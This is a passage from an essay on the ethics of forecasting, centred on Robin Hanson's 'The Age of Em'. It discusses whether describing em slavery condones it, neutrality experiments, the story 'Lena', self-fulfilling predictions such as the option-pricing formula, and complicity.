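Carr's position fits a forecast best. Butterfield's first argument doesn't apply, because nobody in the em world exists yet and so there are no individuals to blame or minds to misjudge. But we can already judge an institution like em slavery from a description of how it would work. Butterfield's point about massacres depends on readers already agreeing that the victims were people. Readers of *The Age of Em* disagree about whether ems are people, so a plain account of a firm deleting a thousand copies will horrify some of them, while others will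 see it as only freeing disk space.

### A future that people can still change

It seems that forecasters should judge more than historians do, because a writer who condemns em slavery might help to prevent it, whereas nothing a historian writes about the Inquisition can help its victims. Similarly, a pathologist can simply record the damage in a dead smoker's lungs, but a doctor who sees the same damage in a living patient should warn the patient.

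The doctor should mostly state facts, though. "If you carry on smoking, you will probably be dead in ten years, and here is how people stop" is more useful than a lecture on the evils of tobacco, because the patient already wants to live. Similarly, most people don't want to create a slave society, so they'll learn more from hearing which laws would prevent one than from hearing that it would be bad.

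This defends a writer who leaves out disapproval, but not one who leaves out the alternatives. Pleasants argues that showing an institution is necessary for a decent way of life justifies it, even if the writer claims only to be explaining it. In the 1940s, the sociologists Kingsley Davis and Wilbert Moore claimed that no developed society could function for long without economic inequality. Davis later insisted that they were explaining inequality and not defending it, a claim Pleasants calls naive or disingenuous.

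Hanson sometimes comes close to this. When Fitch asked him whether contracts could oblige all ems to leave the Earth after a year and a half, for the sake of the humans, he replied, "Yeah, that's just not going to work." But saying that an outcome is hard to prevent is a much weaker claim than saying that it is necessary for a decent life, and only the stronger claim would justify it. An earthquake may be impossible to prevent and still be bad. Hanson also accepts that strong global coordination could stop em wages from collapsing. Readers who take the forecast for a justification are mistaken, but a writer can make that mistake less likely by mentioning what people could do differently.

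Condemning future practices also leaves more room for error than condemning past ones such as the Inquisition, which historians know happened. A futurist who condemns ten possible practices may find that eight never occur and that the worst practice is one they didn't foresee. Butterfield's worry that judgement gets in the way of understanding is therefore more serious for forecasters, because they have so little evidence to correct them if they stop investigating too early.

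### Experiments on explaining and staying neutral

Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, thought that people must not try to understand what had happened there, "because to understand is almost to justify". Many social scientists insist that explaining a crime doesn't excuse it. *Accounting for Evil and Cruelty* (Miller, Gordon and Buddie, 1999) reports three exploratory studies of how explanations affect people's judgements.

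Some participants had to explain why somebody had done something harmful before judging how much that person was to blame, and they were more lenient than those who judged first. Other participants read a researcher's explanation of harmful behaviour, which pointed either to the social situation or to the perpetrator's character. Those who read the situational explanation thought the researcher was more inclined to let the perpetrator off, but Pleasants reports that reading it didn't make them more lenient themselves.

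*Account-giving for a corporate transgression influences moral judgment* found the same effect. In its first experiment, 324 students either had to explain a company's use of child labour or just read about it, and those who explained it condemned it less.

If these results carry over to futurism, a calm explanation is most likely to soften the judgement of its own author. Hanson spent years working out why firms would use spurs, far longer than the few evenings most of his readers spent on the result. They may think that he condones the practice without liking it any better themselves. Pleasants warns, however, that a few minutes in a laboratory can't show what long study does to a reader. He has taught a course on the Holocaust for many years, and has the impression that some of his students become more forgiving as they learn about the social pressures on the killers.

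*When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022) reports eleven experiments on how people judge those who decline to take sides. According to Florida Tech's *Opinion Neutrality Risk*, the experiments involved over 4,000 adults and used written scenarios, real press clips and economic games with money at stake. Participants often suspected that someone who stayed out of a moral dispute secretly disagreed with them, and sometimes trusted that person less than someone who openly disagreed. The distrust appeared when neutrality looked like a tactic, but not when the person seemed to hold a real middle position.

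*Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds* (Kelly, 2026) reports another eleven studies, one with 600 online participants. Gabrielle Adams, one of the researchers, says people see someone who claims to be neutral as "basically as immoral as someone who holds an opposing viewpoint".

This fits the reception of *The Age of Em* quite well. Readers who hated the em world suspected that the book's calm author liked it, and some took him for a misanthrope. The fit isn't perfect, because the experiments dealt with disputes on which people already had opinions, and hardly anyone had an opinion about ems in 2016.

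None of this shows that staying neutral is wrong, because the participants were guessing at motives and may have guessed badly. Many people distrust lawyers who defend murderers, but it would be much worse for a lawyer to announce which of her clients she thought were guilty.

A writer who can foresee a misunderstanding still has some reason to prevent it if doing so takes little effort. This is a decent argument for stating disapproval once, but a poor one for repeating it throughout. Suppose 100,000 people read a book, and 5% of them wrongly conclude that its author approves of slavery. A disclaimer that takes ten seconds to read would take up about 278 hours of readers' time in total. If it corrected all 5,000 mistaken readers, that would be a little over three minutes of reading for each person corrected, which seems well worth it. Repeating the disclaimer on every page would take hundreds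 of times as long to read and correct almost nobody new.

### An encyclopedia entry that condemns

Some flat descriptions make the author's opinion obvious. In January 2021 Sam Hughes, who writes as qntm, published the short story "Lena" in the form of an encyclopedia article about the first working scan of a human brain, made in 2031 from a neurology graduate called Miguel Acevedo. People copy the scan all over the world and put it to work.

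The article never calls this wrong. It notes that Acevedo's scan is popular because it cooperates, whereas most other scans wake up confused and then panic. It recommends telling the scan that the year is 2033, because it works harder when it thinks emulation research is still new and exciting. It mentions, as an encyclopedia would, that the living Acevedo came to regard the scan as the greatest mistake of his life and wanted every copy deleted. The title refers to a photograph of the model Lena Forsén, which engineers used for decades to test image-processing software and which she eventually asked them to retire.

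Readers generally take "Lena" as a furious condemnation. They can do so because its flat voice belongs to an imaginary encyclopedia, not to the author. The encyclopedia comes from a society that no longer notices what it is doing, and the contrast between the tone and the facts is the point of the story. Jonathan Swift used the same method in 1729, when he had a sensible-sounding narrator propose that the Irish poor sell their babies as food. Hanson writes in his own voice, so readers can attribute the calm only to him.

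The choice of facts also matters. Hughes includes Acevedo's regret in the article and describes how operators deceive the scan. The story would be much less disturbing if it described, in the same tone, a scan that enjoyed its work and knew what year it was.

"Lena" also relies on its readers to supply the judgement. Someone who agrees with Caplan that ems feel nothing could read it as a dry article about useful software, and nothing in it would prove them wrong. The story also isn't evidence that firms would treat ems this way. Hanson told Fitch that many people seem "overly persuaded by the detached details of fiction", because a vivid detail makes a scenario feel plausible without supporting it. He's right, and this applies to "Lena" as much as to cheerful stories about uploading. Readers who want to know how likely Acevedo's fate is will need a book more like Hanson's.

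### Reasons to leave the judgement out

Hanson defends leaving out disapproval as a division of labour in which he forecasts and other people evaluate. This is often sensible, and it worked tolerably well here, since plenty of people evaluated the em world once he had described it. But the defence is slightly odd coming from him. According to Fitch, he calls himself "a scholar in general" rather than an economist, and he takes ideas from a very wide range of fields. Someone who forecasts how ems will swear and fall in love can't easily say that ethics is outside his speciality. He would also have to be fairly sure that somebody else would evaluate the future he described, and most books about strange futures don't attract a critic like Caplan.

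Another defence of leaving out disapproval is that readers may suspect a writer who hates a future of exaggerating its horrors. Lackey also points out that people who object to everything soon find that nobody is listening. But the experiments on neutrality suggest that silence can also make readers trust a writer less, so a writer who wants people to believe a forecast would probably do best to state an opinion briefly and move on. Aird notes in *Objecting and quiescing, Aptly* that philosophers have said much more about when we ought to object than about how to do it well, and a writer in Hanson's position mainly needs help with the latter.

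A writer might also stay silent out of respect for readers' ability to make up their own minds. Hanson seems to have felt something like this when he wrote that he was fine with people disliking the em world, "if they understand it". This attitude is attractive, but giving readers an opinion along with the reasons for it, as philosophers routinely do, isn't disrespectful. Steering readers towards a verdict without telling them would be disrespectful, and a writer who claims to have no opinion can do that just as easily.

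The best defence of leaving out disapproval is that a writer who really can't tell whether the em world would be good or bad would be dishonest to condemn it. But that writer should say they can't tell, rather than say nothing. As the essay *Pretending To Be Wise* puts it, "neutrality is a definite judgment". Someone who calls a question evenly balanced is making a claim about the evidence, and that claim may be false.

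A writer can also be unsure whether a future is good overall and still be confident about parts of it. Hanson can reasonably be unsure whether a trillion hard-working ems are better than 8 billion humans, because nobody has a good theory for comparing them. It's much harder to doubt that torturing an em that can feel pain would be wrong. Even a writer who doubts that ems feel anything can say that torturing them would be terrible if they do, and hardly any reader would disagree. Hanson treats ems as people throughout the book, so he could have said it without that condition.

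## Whether describing a future helps to bring it about

If Hanson had included a sentence against torture, readers would have known where he stood, but anyone could still have used the rest of the book. In 2021 the comedy writer Alex Blechman joked about a technology company that proudly announces it has built the Torment Nexus, a device that a novelist had invented as a warning in the classic science fiction novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*.

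A description of something terrible contains much the same information whether or not its author approves. "Lena" condemns what happens to Acevedo's scan, but anyone who reads it still learns to lie to a scan about the year. So whether a book helps to bring about the future it describes probably depends less on its tone than on who reads it and what they can do.

### What the readers would have to be like

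A book can serve as a plan only if its readers want what it describes, can build it, and haven't already thought of it. *The Age of Em* has no instructions for scanning a brain, but it does describe business methods, such as using spurs to cut costs. Em makers probably wouldn't need to read about these. Every programmer knows how to copy and delete a file, and a firm that owned ems would probably think of spurs within a week. Hanson told Fitch that emulations are a very standard assumption in science fiction and futurism, and that the unusual part was applying ordinary social science to them.

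Readers who get an idea from a book may not do what its author expects. The physicist Leo Szilard had read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which includes a war fought with atomic bombs, before he worked out in 1933 how a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. He later said he kept his patent secret because he knew from Wells what his idea could lead to. But in 1939 he helped persuade the American government to look into atomic weapons, because he feared Germany would build them first.

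A book can also attract money and talent to brain emulation, if it reaches people who haven't already committed theirs elsewhere. In a field of fewer than 500 people, a book that recruited 25 more would enlarge the field by more than 5%. These readers would have to find the em world attractive, or at least expect to own ems rather than compete with them for wages.

Making a practice seem normal makes it more likely only if people were holding back because it seemed shameful or bizarre, and if those people have some power over whether it happens. Someone who gets used to the idea of spurs, but has no ems and no say in the law, hasn't made spurs more likely.

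Readers can prevent a predicted future only if they believe the forecast, dislike it, and can act together in time. In *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*, Scott Alexander wonders whether people in 1733 could have predicted the Industrial Revolution if they had thought hard enough, and then delayed it or spared people some of the poverty it caused. That year Samuel Madden, an Irish clergyman, published a novel about letters sent back from the late twentieth century. Madden's future has no new technology, and the letters are mostly about the continuing faults of Catholics, so the novel could not have helped anyone prepare for factories.

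### Predictions that make themselves true or false

A book might also persuade readers that a future is inevitable, so that they stop resisting it. In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, a rumour spreads that a healthy bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once.

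A forecast of ems could work the same way if people's restraint depends on what they expect from others. Suppose ten firms could make ems, and each is willing to hold off as long as at least seven of the other nine do. If they all expect restraint, nobody makes ems. But suppose a book convinces three of them that ems are coming whatever anyone does, and they start work. Each of the remaining seven sees only six others holding off, so they start too. If the book had convinced only two firms, the other eight would have held off.

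Merton also described the opposite case, in which a prediction defeats itself. His example was Marx's forecast that wealth would become more concentrated and workers more miserable. Socialists spread this message, which helped workers to organise, and their unions slowed the process Marx had predicted. Similarly, if governments read Hanson's discussion of em slavery and ban the practice in time, the discussion will have helped to prevent what it described. It will be hard to know, though, whether the warning worked or there was never any danger.

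Belief can help a prediction come true when the outcome depends on what people do, as a bank's survival depends on its depositors. Whether a scan records everything that matters in a brain doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, so optimism could at most bring more funding and speed up the development of scanning. Moore's Law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every couple of years, may be an example of this effect. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, points out that the computer industry used it as a roadmap, which helped to keep it roughly true for decades. Hanson's predictions about wages, laws and customs are more like predictions about a bank, because they concern what people will do.

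### The option formula

Nobody can measure the effect of *The Age of Em* on ems, because ems don't exist. Much better evidence comes from finance, where the sociologist Donald MacKenzie has studied how a formula for pricing options affected the prices it was supposed to explain.

A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price up to a certain date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, gave it firmer foundations. The idea is that a trader can reproduce an option's payoff by buying shares partly with borrowed money and adjusting the mix as the share price moves. If the option costs more than this imitation, a trader can sell the option, buy the imitation, and keep the difference.

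To use the formula, traders have to estimate the share's volatility, meaning how much its price will fluctuate. They can observe every other input. They couldn't easily do the sums on a noisy trading floor, so Black sold traders printed sheets of prices, which they rolled up and carried around.

The first modern options exchange opened in Chicago in the same year. Mathew Gladstein, whose firm had hired Scholes and Merton to supply prices, recalled that on the first day options cost perhaps 30 to 40% more than the formula's price. The economist Mark Rubinstein found that prices from August 1976 to August 1978 typically differed from the formula's by about 2%. For options on share indexes, introduced in the 1980s, the gap was about 1%.

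These figures don't measure quite the same thing, so the convergence may be less dramatic than it looks. Gladstein compared prices with the formula using an estimate of volatility. Rubinstein avoided estimating it by taking pairs of options on the same share and using whatever volatility fitted each pair best. His 2% therefore shows that traders priced options consistently with each other, but not that the general level of prices was right.

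Traders could produce this consistency themselves. Suppose someone runs the formula backwards and finds that the price of one option implies a volatility of 25%, while another option on the same share, expiring on the same day, implies 30%. According to the formula, the two should match. A trader who believes the formula therefore buys the first option, pushing its price up, and sells the second, pushing its price down. Rubinstein's test looked for precisely these discrepancies, as MacKenzie (2006) notes in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, so such trades removed evidence against the formula.

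The formula also helped make its own assumptions more realistic. Black and Scholes had assumed that investors could borrow freely to buy shares, which American rules forbade. *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) describes how professional options traders were later allowed to borrow all the money for their shares, provided they held about the number calculated with the formula. The exchange's lawyer also credited the formula with ending complaints that options were a form of gambling. This is the clearest example of a description making something seem normal, and it worked because regulators were among the people it reassured.

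MacKenzie doesn't think just any formula could have become true through use. If Black and Scholes had mistakenly published prices twice as high, people who relied on those prices would have kept losing money to people who didn't, and would eventually have stopped using them.

Mixon (2009), in *Option markets and implied volatility*, gives the formula less credit after comparing American options from the 1870s with modern ones. For a $100 share with a volatility of 30%, the formula prices a typical one-month option at about $3.45. Traders in the 1870s would have priced it at about $6.20, as if the volatility were 54%, and traders on a modern exchange would price it at about $4.15, as if the volatility were 36%. Mixon finds that prices moved closer to the formula as soon as the Chicago exchange opened, and concludes that the exchange was the main cause. Gladstein's story gives this some support,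 since the gap on the first day was 30 to 40%, already well below the 80% of the 1870s. But a few traders were using the formula that day, so it's hard to separate its effect completely from that of the exchange.

The fit became much worse after the stock market crash of October 1987 and hasn't recovered. *On Performativity* (2017) takes the crash as proof that the formula never became self-fulfilling. That seems too strong, because a prediction can make itself true for ten years and then stop. The formula may even have helped end its own success. Before the crash, many big investors used a technique based on option theory that required them to sell more as prices fell. This probably made the crash worse, though MacKenzie thinks it's impossible to say by how much.

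People can also use a model to help prevent what it describes. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, discuss models associated with the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, whose work allowed for wild jumps in prices. People in finance adopted these models to make the world they described less likely. Somebody who read Hanson's chapters on competition in order to write a law protecting ems would be using them for much the same reason.

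*The Age of Em* has had much less chance than the formula to influence its subject. A trader with one of Black's sheets could act on it alone and make money the same day, but nobody can yet create an em. If ems arrive, firms that try Hanson's methods will keep the ones that save money, and their competitors will copy them. The book might speed this up, but firms would probably find the profitable methods without it. It could have a larger effect on the law, because a parliament that believed subsistence wages were inevitable might never try to prevent them.

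### Sliding from "if" to "then"

Nordmann, a philosopher of science, thinks a lot of writing about the ethics of future technology misleads people about what is coming. It starts by supposing that a technology is possible, then moves to a consequence that needs attention now. This makes something merely possible start to look inevitable.

One of his examples is that if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. That's reasonable, but some people shorten it to the claim that anyone who questions research on immortality today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. People could easily make the same mistake about ems. If emulation were possible, whoever made the first ems would have great influence over how ems lived, but it doesn't follow that decent people should hurry to make them.

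Nordmann also objects that "ethical concern is a scarce resource", and that people who devote it to incredible futures have less for technologies already changing lives. In *Ethics, speculation, and values*, the philosopher Rebecca Roache replies that the issue of speculation is a red herring. She argues that a ban on excessively speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects.

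Roache has the stronger argument about attention. An unlikely future can deserve some thought if it would be terrible and easier to prevent now than later. Both are true of em slavery, since it would be much easier to pass a law giving ems the right to leave before any firm depended on their staying. But her reply doesn't excuse the slide from "if" to "then", which is a mistake even when the subject is worth discussing.

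Nordmann's comparison with global warming suggests how to avoid the mistake. When people say that the Netherlands will be under water if current trends continue, they then ask whether the trends will continue and what could stop them, rather than working out an ethics for a drowned country. A writer on ems could similarly keep returning to how well scanning works, who is paying for it, and which laws would apply.

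Hanson partly avoids the slide. He told Fitch that he defines a scenario by a set of assumptions and then makes predictions given them, so his "if" comes at the beginning and covers the whole book. But the subtitle, *Work, Love, and Life when Robots Rule the Earth*, uses "when" instead of "if". After several hundred pages on what ems do, many readers will have stopped thinking about the assumptions.

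At least one expert may have read the book this way. The political scientist Henry Farrell objected that social science can't support such specific predictions. In *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*, Hanson guessed that Farrell had taken the forecasts to be much more confident than Hanson meant them to be. Hanson explained that he had made a single best guess, with wide uncertainty around it.

Hanson's odds of less than one in a thousand for a completely accurate forecast are less of a warning than they seem. Suppose a book makes 100 independent predictions and each has a 93% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is

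0.93^100 ≈ 0.0007,

or about one in 1,400, yet on average 93 of them will come true. The same low odds would also fit a book that was wrong about nearly everything. To keep the "if" in mind, readers need to know how likely ems are to arrive at all, and which of the predictions are the shakiest.

### When a contribution becomes complicity

Suppose a firm one day runs a million ems and doesn't let them quit. The firm is to blame, but some of the other people who helped make this possible may share responsibility.

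The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part made no difference. He discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. About a thousand planes took part, and the city would still have burned with one plane fewer. Kutz thinks everyone who dropped the bombs is responsible because they all meant to play their part, though almost none of them would be if responsibility required making a difference.

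Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin put more weight on causal contribution. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they argue that people can be complicit in a wrong they hate if they knew or should have known that they were contributing to it. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes complicity worse but isn't required for it. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, for example, aid agencies fed refugees in camps that the killers controlled, and the killers took some of the supplies. The agencies only wanted to save lives, but they could see that they were also helping the killers. Lepora and Goodin also think that being complicit can sometimes be right, all things considered, when refusing would do too much harm.

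It therefore matters how much someone contributed, what they knew, and what they were trying to do. It also seems to matter whether somebody else would have done the same in their place, because a replaceable contributor makes less difference to the outcome and so, on a causal account, may be less to blame. Kutz would give this excuse much less weight, since every bomber crew could have used it.

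All these tests favour Hanson. He could contribute to em slavery only through the free decisions of people he has never met. He knew that some firms might enslave ems, but not which ones or whether any ever would. He wasn't trying to help such firms, so Kutz's account doesn't apply to him. He is fairly replaceable as a source of the idea, though less so as a source of the economics, which lawmakers could use as easily as slave owners could. The same defence applies to Hughes and "Lena".

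A researcher who builds brain scanners contributes much more, because nobody can make an em without one. But today's researchers mostly want to understand brains and treat diseases, and have no particular reason to expect that a future firm will use their work to enslave anyone. Baum's case for slowing such research doesn't depend on blaming them. A researcher who joined a company after reading its plans for ems who can't quit, however, would know what her scanner was for, and would be taking part in the project whatever she felt about it.

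She might say that the company would simply hire someone else. In such a small field, though, replacing her could take a while. If her work brings the project forward by three months, and a ban later frees all the ems on a date that doesn't depend on her, then a million ems running at human speed spend an extra

1,000,000 × 0.25 = 250,000 years

in forced labour between them. So even a researcher whom the company could eventually replace may do enormous harm. If the company had an equally good candidate ready to start the same day, she would make almost no difference, but on Kutz's view she would still be complicit.

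An investor is usually the easiest of the three to replace, because anyone's money will do. If a company wants $200 million and investors have offered $300 million, withdrawing a $10 million offer won't delay anything. But an investor can ask to see the accounts. If free ems earn $4 an hour and the company expects to pay $1, which only covers hardware and energy, the investor ought to ask why the workers won't leave for a better job. An investor who doesn't ask can't plausibly claim ignorance later. Asking, and then investing because the ems can't leave, means hoping to profit from the wrong itself, which seems worse than anything the author or most researchers have done.

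Investors can also have more power than the others to prevent the wrong. A large investor could refuse to fund the company unless it let its ems quit. That would do much more good than a small investor's quiet withdrawal, if the company couldn't easily find the money elsewhere.

Hanson's moral position would change if a company that forbade its ems to quit hired him to advise it on which workers to copy. He would then know who was using his ideas and for what, and he would be helping the company directly. He couldn't excuse himself by pointing out that his book already contained the same advice, because the company would be paying him to make that advice work.
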